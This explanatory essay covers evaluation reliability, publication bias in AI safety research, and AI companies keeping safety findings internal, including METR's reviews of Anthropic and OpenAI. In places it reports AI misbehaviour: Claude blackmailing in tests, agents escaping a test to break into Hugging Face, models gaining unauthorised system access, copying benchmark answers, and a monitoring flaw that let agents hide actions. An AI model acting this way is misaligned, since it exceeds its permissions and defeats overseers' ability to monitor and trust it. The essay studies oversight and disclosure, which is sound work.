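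By November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and none met Epoch's standard on any task. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. These weaknesses matter for anyone who uses AI to write an evaluation. If the program has a fault like the text limit, it may run without any error message, and the low scores will seem to reflect the model's ability. To catch the fault, someone has to doubt the scores and read the failed runs.

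Checking is getting cheaper too, at least when people can list the kinds of error to look for. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how well AI can find errors in research papers that evaluate government policies. The best models missed more than two-thirds of the errors in early 2025, but in July 2026 one found 99% on the part of the benchmark with one error at a time. The cost of finding half of the errors fell about 90-fold in a year. The method depends on a catalogue of known errors, and deciding whether an evaluation measures the right thing is a different problem. Still, anyone who claims that checking will stay expensive needs to specify which kind of checking they mean.

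AI coding also weakens one of the usual reasons for sharing a tool, which is to save other people from writing it themselves. Researchers can have an AI write a small program that does only what they need, and they may understand it better than a large library. A commenter on Hughes and Perez's guide was already advising people to minimize their use of libraries they didn't understand.

The drawback is that results become harder to compare. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an Epoch AI analysis of four popular libraries for running benchmarks. The libraries used different prompts and settings for the same science test, and one model's score ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration. On a coding test, changing the software that controls the model and gives it tools changed the score by up to 15 percentage points. As code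 gets easier to write, a shared tool becomes valuable mainly because many people have checked it and everyone knows its settings.

### Reasons not to release a tool

Apart from the danger of misuse, the most practical reason to keep a tool private is the work of supporting it. Users send questions, bug reports and requests, and a small team that answers them has less time for research. Arcadia Impact's staff shortage shows that this burden is real. But researchers can publish code so that others can check a paper, and say clearly that they won't maintain it. They can also offer an evaluation to a collection such as Inspect Evals, although the collection's maintainers then have to look after it.

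A more serious objection is that a popular tool can spread an error to all its users. TransformerLens, for example, used to adjust a model's weights by default when loading it. Its new loading method leaves the weights unchanged unless the user asks for the old behaviour. Larson explains this in the release notes, but a researcher who switched without reading them could get different internal measurements from the same model without warning.

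Suppose that five teams each write their own version of a test, and each version has a 20% chance of containing a serious bug. Alternatively, all five could use a shared version that more people have checked, with a 5% chance of a serious bug. (These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the teams make mistakes independently.)

| | Five separate versions | One shared version |
|---|---|---|
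| Chance that a particular team has a serious bug | 20% | 5% |
| Chance that all five teams do | 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.03% | 5% |

Sharing a tool makes each team's result more reliable, but it also makes all the teams far more likely to be wrong at the same time. If teams wrote separate versions and one had a bug, their results would probably differ, which would prompt someone to look for the bug. For tests that decide whether a company releases a model, it therefore seems worth paying at least one team to write its own version while the others use the shared one.

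Writing separate code does not help if the fault is in the test questions. OpenAI used to recommend SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming ability, and it uses results from such tests when deciding whether a model is safe to release. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that when the company reviewed the 731 public tasks, a process combining AI agents with a human researcher judged 27.4% of them flawed, and a parallel review by five software developers judged 34.1% flawed. In one task, the instructions called for a single space but the hidden check required two. The best models had scored 80.3%, so even on the lower count they must have passed some of the flawed tasks. Some checks accepted incomplete solutions, and some models had copied the answer from the project's history.

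*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviews about 100 studies of problems with benchmarks and warns that people trust benchmarks too much. That is a reason to examine shared tests more closely, but keeping them private would not improve them. Outsiders could find faults in SWE-Bench Pro because they had access to it, and the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had dropped it from its coding index before OpenAI withdrew its support. A company's private test could have just as many faults without outsiders knowing.

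But public access is not always enough. Epoch AI now reviews other people's benchmarks, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the results for eight of them in *The Epoch Brief*. One passed, three were flawed, and Epoch did not have enough information to judge the other four.

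## What is lost when failed experiments go unreported?

A negative result is a finding that a method failed, did no better than a baseline, or gave results that other researchers could not reproduce. When researchers don't report these findings, published methods look better than they are, and other teams spend months on ideas that somebody has already tried.

### What a reader can infer from a failure

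In many failed machine learning experiments, a method does worse than a baseline. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes new methods that do not beat existing ones from established methods that do worse than people expected. Failures of established methods are easier to publish, and they can redirect a lot of effort, as Google DeepMind's results on sparse autoencoders did. Readers can infer from either kind of failure that the baseline is probably the better choice for a similar task with similar data. The failure is much weaker evidence about other tasks, or about whether a better version of the method would beat the baseline.

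What a failed replication means depends on how closely it followed the original. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, distinguish repeating an experiment with the same set-up from testing the same finding with a different method or dataset. If the same set-up gives a different result, the original finding may have been a fluke or a mistake. If the finding disappears only when the method or dataset changes, it may be true but narrower than it first appeared.

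In *Alignment Backfire* (2026), for example, a safety intervention on groups of AI agents running on a Llama model reduced a measure of pathological behaviour in English but increased it in Japanese. Two other models showed the benefit in English but not the harm in Japanese, so the paper limits its claim about Japanese to Llama.

An inconclusive experiment could not have settled the question either way. Suppose a new monitor catches 30 of 50 attacks and the baseline catches 27 of another 50. The new monitor's catch rate is 6 percentage points higher, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 13 points lower to 25 points higher, so a reader cannot infer that the two are equally good.

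To show that something makes no meaningful difference, researchers need enough data to rule out any difference that would matter. Gringras, in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, collected 62,808 observations of six leading models to see whether scaffolds, the software that organises a model's work on a task, make it less safe. Two of the three kinds of scaffold changed the results by less than one percentage point, a null result precise enough for a developer to use.

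### How the record becomes too positive

Publication bias is the distortion that arises when researchers and journals publish positive results more often than negative ones. Suppose 20 teams test a useless method, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, a result that looks like success by luck. The chance that at least one team gets a false positive is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If all 20 teams publish, readers will see about one success and 19 failures, which is what chance alone would produce. If only successes are published, there is a 64% chance that the literature will contain evidence that the method works and none that it doesn't. The successful team may have done everything correctly and not know that the others exist.

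With AI agents, one researcher can run as many experiments as all 20 teams. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, points out that another run takes seconds and costs pennies, and that researchers can vary the model, the prompt and the rules for discarding answers. To show the effect of these choices, Vaccaro tested language models in 2,430 ways for anchoring, the tendency to let an arbitrary number influence an estimate. A researcher could have claimed that the models had a strong human-like bias, no bias or the opposite bias, depending on which results they reported. They could even have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a check on the finding.

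Some of the best evidence from machine learning concerns fluid-flow equations. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found 82 papers that compared machine-learning methods with standard numerical methods on speed. Of these, 76 claimed to beat the standard method, 4 reported losing to it, and 2 had similar or mixed results.

But 60 of the 76 papers that favored machine learning had used a weak baseline. A common mistake was to compare a fast, rough machine-learning method with a standard method set to be slow and precise, even though the standard method can also run faster at lower precision. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method did better in seven. They chose mainly highly cited papers, so this doesn't give a rate for the whole field, but the original score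 of 76 to 4 clearly overstated machine learning's advantage.

There is much less direct evidence from AI safety. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim. Only one met Navaie's standard for complete reporting, though nine discussed their limitations in some depth. Navaie coded all the papers alone, and with so few papers the true share citing an independent check could be as high as 28%. Published papers also don't show how many failures their authors left out.

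AI systems that do research could worsen the bias towards positive findings, since they learn from the same published literature. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, estimates that about 92% of published claims in psychology appear successful, while only 36% held up in a large replication project. An AI system that searches this literature, writes hypotheses from it and grades them could favour positive findings at each step. Chauhan multiplies three assumed factors, 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2, to get a total distortion of about 2.2. The direction of this effect is plausible, but its size is a guess because nobody has measured the factors in a working system.

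### What repetition costs

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a failed project takes 3 person-months and a week to write up. Four later teams would repeat it, and each has an even chance of finding the report first and dropping the idea. The expected saving is

4 × 0.5 × 3 = 6 person-months

The week spent writing the report reduces this only slightly. Even if only one other team were going to repeat the project, the report would be worth writing if that team had more than about a one-in-twelve chance of finding it.

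As experiments become easier to run, publication bias probably becomes a bigger problem than repetition. If AI agents can redo a three-month project in three days, repeating it wastes little time, and a team may reasonably prefer a new run to a stranger's report. But easier experiments also let people test many more useless ideas, which produces more false positives.

Unreported failures can also prolong interest in a method that is already popular. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) was meant to identify what a model represents as true without using labelled examples. Aaron Scher recalls in *Aaron Scher's Shortform* that the alignment community took four to eight months to decide that CCS was bad, although many people had read the original paper. He admits that this account is contentious and oversimplified, but it shows how reports of early failures might have saved time.

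### Why researchers keep failures to themselves

In 2024, the publisher Springer Nature surveyed 11,069 researchers in 166 countries about null results, which are results that do not support the hypothesis being tested. *The benefits of sharing null results* reports that 85% thought sharing them was important. Among those who had obtained null results, 68% had shared them in some form, but only 30% had submitted them to a journal.

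*Challenges in publishing null results in a journal* gives the concerns of 1,489 researchers who valued sharing their null results but had not tried to. Each researcher could choose more than one concern.

| Concern | Share |
|---|---|
| Journals are unlikely to accept null results | 69% |
| Not knowing which journal to submit to | 52% |
| Not having known that journals publish null results | 37% |
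| Fewer citations | 35% |
| No incentive | 32% |
| Too time-consuming | 20% |
| Feeling embarrassed or like a failure | 16% |

The fear of rejection seems exaggerated. Of the 2,119 respondents who had submitted a paper based mainly on null results, 58% said a journal had accepted their latest one. However, they had probably submitted their stronger results, and some had to try several journals. One Danish researcher's team tried twelve and had to make the paper sound less negative. An American physicist's group was accepted by its fourth choice, but colleagues missed the paper and continued to describe the disproved idea as plausible but untested.

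Readers did use other people's null results. In the same survey, 27% had changed planned research to avoid duplicating one, and 13% had cancelled planned research for that reason. Changing a plan saves less work than dropping it, so the example's figure of six person-months is probably too high.

The survey covers science in general, and people who care about null results were probably more likely to answer it. Springer Nature also earns money from publishing papers. AI safety researchers can post on forums instead, so rejection by journals should matter less to them. The time needed to write up a failed experiment and the lack of reward for doing so could still put them off.

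### Whether failures teach anything

A common objection is that most failed projects show only that someone carried them out badly. Scher argues that in AI safety, a failure is almost no evidence against a technique unless the reader believes the researchers were competent.

An example with invented numbers shows how much competence matters. Suppose a method has an even chance of being useful, and a useless method fails 95% of the time. A skilled team would get a useful method to work 80% of the time. If this team fails, the chance that the method is useful falls to

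0.2 / (0.2 + 0.95) ≈ 17%

Readers learn much less from the failure of an inexperienced team that would succeed with a useful method only 20% of the time. Afterward, the chance that the method is useful is still 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.95) ≈ 46%.

Karl and colleagues reply that positive results have the same weakness, since a small improvement can come from lucky settings or a carefully chosen dataset. They want reviewers to judge how well researchers designed and ran the experiment, whatever the result. That is sensible, but failures need more explanation than successes. One sound demonstration is enough to show that a method can work, but a method that fails once might still work in the many settings that weren't tried.

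Researchers can answer much of this objection by first running the method on a task where others have already made it work. If it succeeds there and fails on the new task, a bug is a less likely explanation for the failure. They should also release the code and say how many settings they tried.

Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, sorts failures into flawed experiments, sound experiments that found no effect, and cases where nobody can tell which. Lee thinks sound null results are almost always informative, but flawed experiments are worth reporting only when the mistake is common enough that a warning would help. By this standard, many failed projects are not worth a paper. A false report of failure can also lead others to abandon a good method.

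### Committing before the results are known

With pre-registration, researchers publicly record their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before they collect data. For experiments with AI agents, researchers using Vaccaro's template specify the exact model version, the full prompts and the rules for handling refused answers. They must also disclose how many prompts they tried while preparing the experiment. Trying fifteen prompts is not misconduct, but readers should know, because the researchers may have kept the one that gave the result they expected.

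Pre-registration makes selective reporting easier to spot, but it does not oblige anyone to publish. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) notes that it leaves the "file-drawer problem" unsolved, since failed experiments can still go unpublished. The project behind the paper therefore keeps a catalogue of every idea it tried, including the abandoned ones and the lessons from them. It also committed its plans to a public repository before each pilot. However, the paper acknowledges no evidence exists that a script written to enforce the procedure ever ran. Pre-registration works better if someone outside the project checks it.

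In a registered report, reviewers judge the question and the method in advance, and the journal promises to publish the results whatever they are, if the researchers follow the plan. Lee cites a comparison in psychology in which 96% of 152 standard papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of 71 registered reports. The gap is so large that selective publication and flexible analysis probably explain much of it, though some of it may come from researchers choosing registered reports for ideas they already doubt.

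AI research has been slow to adopt registered reports. In an older column in AAAI's magazine, Gundersen found that none of the top twenty AI journals offered them. They fit conferences badly because they require one review before the experiment and another after it, while a conference usually has a single deadline. They also suit only experiments that test a definite hypothesis. NeurIPS held workshops on pre-registration in 2020 and 2021, but Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams describe them as small initiatives with few submissions.

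Karl and colleagues suggest a quicker version, in which reviewers first see a finished paper with the results removed. This would stop reviewers from rejecting a paper at that stage because its method did worse than the alternatives. It would do less about failures that authors never write up, because authors already know their results when they decide whether to submit.

Registered reports would work best in AI safety for comparisons that researchers can plan well ahead, such as running the same methods on the next generation of models. They are a poor fit for a two-week exploration of something strange in a new model, because the review would take longer than the research.

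### The registry that nobody seems to have built

In *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, Scher proposed a registry where researchers would submit their plans before running experiments. Ideally, a linked journal would guarantee publication of the results. The registry would show people what others had already tried, and AI systems might eventually combine thousands of small findings to predict how a new model will behave.

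Scher also listed many problems. Someone would have to keep out incompetent work, and the people best able to do so might have more valuable things to do. Private research would be missing. Leaving out dangerous research could create visible gaps that show newcomers where to look, though Scher suspected this argument was too broad, since it would apply to any clear overview of the field. A researcher who registered a study and then withheld the results as too dangerous would also reveal something.

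Scher concluded that the registry did not seem like a very good idea, given its costs and its chances of success. No one had replied to the proposal in Scher's thread by September 2025, and there is no sign that anyone built the registry. As cheaper measures, Scher suggested that well-known researchers speak up for publishing negative results and that funders offer small grants for writing them up.

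### Short notes and replications

Researchers can report failed experiments in short notes without a new institution. *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (boristhebrave, 2025) describes independent projects from a sabbatical, several of which failed quickly. The author posted write-ups on LessWrong of the ones that "still have something to say". A note like this can take hours instead of the week in the earlier example, and it does not have to persuade a reviewer that the failure is surprising.

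Notes on failed experiments help only if people find them. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a yearly survey of the field organised around some 800 links, also tracks "things which didn't pan out". Lee argues that failures used to go unpublished because searching for them took longer than trying again, and that language models have removed this reason. That is likely to be true of public notes with clear descriptions, but Lee's proposed experiments on whether failure reports improve a model's predictions concern clinical trials and had not been run.

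Researchers who publish a successful result can also add a paragraph on what they tried first, since they have little to lose by admitting to earlier failures. Karl and colleagues point to a 2022 image-recognition contest that encouraged its entrants to do this.

Replications take more work, and few venues welcome them. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) names two that do, a journal on recommender systems that publishes reproduction studies and a conference on information retrieval with a special track for them. It also mentions a master's course at TU Delft in which students reproduce published work, which gives them a reason to do it even if no journal will publish the results. In AI safety, the Alignment Journal welcomes negative results but did not at first welcome replications.

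Navaie would require that at least one independent team try to break each major safety claim. That would be expensive, and outsiders often cannot repeat an experiment on a company's private model. If the budget is limited, it makes sense to start with the findings that many later projects build on and those that developers cite when deciding whether to release a model.

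## What is lost when AI companies keep safety findings internal?

When an experiment involves an unreleased model or a company's own monitoring system, outsiders usually learn the result only if the company shares it.

### What employees say about publishing

*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay, draws on a search for several companies' publication policies and on testimony from their current and former staff. It reports confidence that leading AI companies keep some safety research internal, but much less confidence about why. Several of the witnesses are anonymous, and the accounts of OpenAI conflict.

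Calvin French-Owen, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that most of its safety work goes unpublished and that the company should do more to publish it. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher, says that OpenAI publishes most of its research on existential risk (risk of human extinction or something comparable). Both could be right, because French-Owen was describing all safety work, and most of what he saw concerned practical risks such as hate speech and bioweapons. Suppose a company finishes 80 projects on practical risks and publishes 20, and finishes 20 on existential risk and publishes 15. It would have published 35% of its safety work but 75% of its research on existential risk.

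Steven Adler, a former employee, met resistance on several projects that drew attention to existential risk. Gao, by contrast, has not felt pressured, but warns that an average colleague who tried to do the same work might say otherwise.

Two other former OpenAI employees spoke anonymously. One, a policy researcher, said that getting approval had become harder over the years, especially for a paper that described a problem without a solution. The other said that the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much more capable than people, had mostly been free to publish. OpenAI has since disbanded that team. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left the company in 2024, described to Fortune (2024) a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI and the growing influence of the communications and lobbying staff. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.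 These accounts suggest that warnings and policy papers met more resistance than technical work, but they come from too few people to establish this.

Google DeepMind had the most formal restriction. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make Gemini look worse than its rivals. However, the embargo was not specifically about safety, and the report does not show how many safety papers it delayed. A month before the report, the company's interpretability team published its disappointing results on sparse autoencoders.

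The accounts from Anthropic are more favourable, but both come from anonymous people in senior or prominent positions. In late 2023, one said the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, although it did not publish everything. In 2025, another said researchers were "generally very free to publish things" and that teams weighed the usefulness of a paper against the effort of writing it.

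### Why companies hold findings back

The most ordinary reason safety findings go unpublished is lack of time. According to the essay, most unpublished safety research is probably explained by the effort of writing and by results that seem too incremental for a paper. The second Anthropic account supports this, and engineers elsewhere also leave useful improvements undocumented.

Commercial advantage is the best-documented reason for withholding findings, because a company has openly acknowledged it. In November 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained why the company had removed so much from an outside assessment of how fast its research was moving. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

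His second reason is the dual-use argument for secrecy. Both reasons call for removing the same passages, so readers cannot tell which mattered more. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and called this a trade-off.

Companies probably have more reason to guard safety methods that also make their products reliable. A commenter on the essay pointed out that customers have little reason to pay extra for a vendor that lowers the risk of human extinction, because everyone shares that risk whichever vendor they choose. But customers will pay for a model that cheats less on coding tasks.

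Something similar has happened with self-driving cars. In interviews that Sandhaus and colleagues published in 2025, people in the industry described safety knowledge as a competitive edge, and one called crash data "the new gold". But this knowledge is more valuable to them than it has so far been to chatbot makers, because a company must show that its driverless cars are safe before it can put them on the road.

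The evidence that companies withhold findings to avoid embarrassment comes from the former DeepMind researchers and some of the former OpenAI staff. Anthropic's experience shows why a company might worry. It reported that in tests Claude sometimes resorted to blackmail or contacted the authorities about a user's wrongdoing, and a reader of the essay recalled many news articles vilifying Claude for it. Another reader thought Anthropic had presented the whistleblowing as a desirable feature, although the system card had listed it among "concerning extremes". Anthropic would have avoided both reactions if it had kept the results internal.

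None of these employees mentions legal exposure. The essay's closest example is General Motors, which knew about a faulty ignition switch that could shut off a moving car's engine and disable its airbags. About ten years later, it recalled 2.5 million vehicles, paid compensation on 399 claims, including 124 for deaths, and forfeited $900 million to the US government. The case is better evidence that hiding safety problems is expensive than that companies should avoid writing them down, which a cautious lawyer might conclude.

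The essay also suggests that a company might hide a safety method that would be too expensive to use, because publishing it would invite criticism for not using it. This is possible, but the essay gives no example.

### What other researchers lose

When companies do not share their methods, each needs its own team for every problem. Outsiders have to guess what those teams have done. They may spend months on something a company has already tried, or avoid an obvious question because they assume a company has answered it. The second mistake is harder to notice because it produces no duplicate work.

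Repeated work can still be useful, because an outside group that rediscovers a company's method can publish it for everyone. One of the anonymous OpenAI witnesses said that breakthroughs tend to spread informally. That would help companies whose staff live near one another but do little for researchers in other countries.

Secrecy could also leave other companies with weaker safeguards. The essay's example is from July 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The essay suggests that research from other companies might have prevented this, but doesn't identify any unpublished method that would have. It also describes a possible benefit of secrecy, which is that companies have to build their own safety teams, and people who develop a method may understand it better and apply it more carefully. The harms of secrecy are plausible, but outsiders can't measure them without knowing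 what the companies have withheld.

### The examples missing from Anthropic's risk report

There is better evidence for another loss, the public's ability to check what companies say about their own safety. In August 2026, Anthropic released a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026), which argues that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models is low. The report's case on misalignment has eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. The fifth and sixth are that safeguards would probably limit the harm if a model were misaligned.

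For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the internal version of the report. Examples that appeared only in that version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment as of July 2026 was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and they gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

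Someone who read only the public version could therefore reach the same conclusion as METR for the wrong reason. Having the right reason will matter more as models improve and the argument from limited abilities weakens.

Leaving out examples can mislead readers even if nobody intends it. Suppose a company's monitoring caught 14 of 20 incidents, or 70%. If the company removes five of the six failures because they contain confidential details, readers will see 14 successes in 15 cases, or 93%. They could correct for this if the company still published the totals.

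METR's review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's report, so METR could not look for incidents that the report had left out. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change any conclusions during the company's check before publication. Anthropic let an unflattering judgement appear, which counts against the idea that it withheld the examples simply to avoid embarrassment. But without the examples, readers cannot tell whether METR gave them the right weight.

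### When the private estimate is less certain

In the public version of the same risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

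The public wording was consistent with the central estimate but left out the uncertainty. METR also disagreed with the report about where the models stood relative to Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold.

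METR then studied the speed of research at Anthropic in more depth. Between August and October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company, examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

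METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what was holding the research back. Readers can see some of the benchmark analysis, but it is inconclusive. Scores on Anthropic's own index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, while an analysis that included other developers' models gave 1.4. Readers have to trust METR's judgement about how to weigh these figures against the evidence they cannot see.

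Trust of this kind depends on METR's independence. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it used free access to the company's models. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. The public therefore knows that METR did not complete the check, but not what it would have found.

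### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during an investigation of a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

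Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR, but was given no details of what he had said or when. He added that "talking to METR was my job." Balesni said he was told that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property and denied it, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety committees, quoted in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Korbak believed he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni believed the company had put its near-term interests before safety.

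OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company says that a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It says that the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that it has never dismissed anyone for doing so. It also says that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations.

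OpenAI has not described the violations publicly, so outsiders cannot tell whose account is right. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi acknowledges that OpenAI may have legal or ethical reasons for its silence, but expects the dismissals to discourage others from speaking. Employees who do not know what they are allowed to share may decide it is safest to tell reviewers as little as possible. The three researchers asked OpenAI to explain clearly how staff may work with outside organisations, which would help whichever account is true. OpenAI says it strongly agrees with the letter's recommendations.

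### Measuring disclosure

The 2025 AI Agent Index looked for safety information about 30 AI agents, using public sources and correspondence with their developers. For 25 of them, it found no published results from internal safety tests. This shows that nondisclosure is widespread, though developers may have run tests and kept the results private. Some agents also run on another company's model, whose system card may cover part of the risk.

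The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which had a new edition in July 2026, uses expert judgement instead. A panel grades companies on their safety practices, using public information and the companies' survey answers. The grades cover much more than disclosure, so a company could raise its grade by publishing a better policy without releasing more of its findings.

Counting a company's safety papers can mislead, though it seems more direct than the conference count. Ten minor papers count for more than one important one, and outsiders don't know how many projects the company finished. A company that publishes 40 papers from 200 projects will look more open than one that publishes 30 from 40. This measure also shares the conference count's problems with fuzzy categories and work published elsewhere. *On closed-door AI safety research* proposes tracking how a company's publication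 of safety papers changes over time compared with its other papers. This would reveal a sudden drop in safety publishing, but would still miss work that the company had never published.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must report critical safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally. They may redact trade secrets, but must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it.

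New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has broadly similar requirements. In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the authorities. Many of them have signed a code of practice that calls for detailed reports on each model, but these go to the EU's AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary.

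These rules all cover risks and incidents, and none creates a general duty to publish research. Suppose a company discovers that a promising method for monitoring models fails when the models reason at length. If it relies on that method for a model it is about to release, the failure should affect its risk assessment, and a summary may become public. If it abandons the method before release, it can keep the finding to itself, and other companies may go on using the method.

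The contents of companies' frameworks also affect what the public learns. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, criticised Anthropic for writing a separate compliance framework, which he said was weaker than its main safety policy and had no binding provisions on internal use. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility and pointed out that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

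*On closed-door AI safety research* raises the possibility of going further, with a law requiring companies to publish safety research, but warns that it would be hard to enforce. Companies might relabel safety projects as capabilities research, or do fewer of them. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned around the time of the dismissals. In a statement quoted by thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argues that people need to look beyond specific rules and new laws to the culture inside the companies.

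### Sharing with competitors and outside reviewers

Companies can share findings with one another without publishing them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023, exists partly to help them do this. In March 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement through the forum to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying advances in what models can do, including their ability to act autonomously.

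Companies could use a private channel to share findings that their lawyers or press officers would never let them publish. But the public description of the agreement mentions dangers and does not appear to cover companies' methods for countering them, such as ways of training or monitoring models. The full text is not public, so it is unclear how binding the agreement is, and the signatures alone are weak evidence that companies share much. A commenter on the essay asked how many full-time staff the forum has, what its budget is and what its workshops have achieved. The essay's author could not answer and withdrew an earlier recommendation to support the forum.

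Confidential outside review has a better record, though a short one. The terms of these reviews have varied considerably, even among those METR took part in.

| Review in 2026 | What the reviewers could see | What they could tell the public |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies' internal use of AI agents, February–March | Confidential information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Their findings, and that no redactions mattered to the conclusions except where noted |
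| OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, July–August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary, without being able to disclose redactions |
| Anthropic's case on misalignment, October | The internal risk report only | The whole review, though Anthropic could have vetoed it |
| Anthropic's pace of research, August–October | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | The main conclusions, and that most of the key evidence was redacted |

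The first review is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk of agents operating outside their developers' control. The report states that the companies redacted little that mattered, which is useful to readers even though they cannot see the evidence.

OpenAI set stricter terms for the second. METR and the non-profit Redwood Research each sent one researcher, and they found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The company says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this. Other companies that might have similar flaws learned much less from the exercise than OpenAI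 did.

Reviewers can also find mistakes in a company's reasoning. When METR (2026) examined an earlier Anthropic report, from February, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. It also thought the survey was too small and crude to support much of a conclusion. METR still agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, partly because its own later tests had shown the model's limits, but it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

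Preparing for an outside review can also reveal what a company's own search missed. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. While gathering material for METR in August, staff noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million for Claude to read, and Claude's review found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

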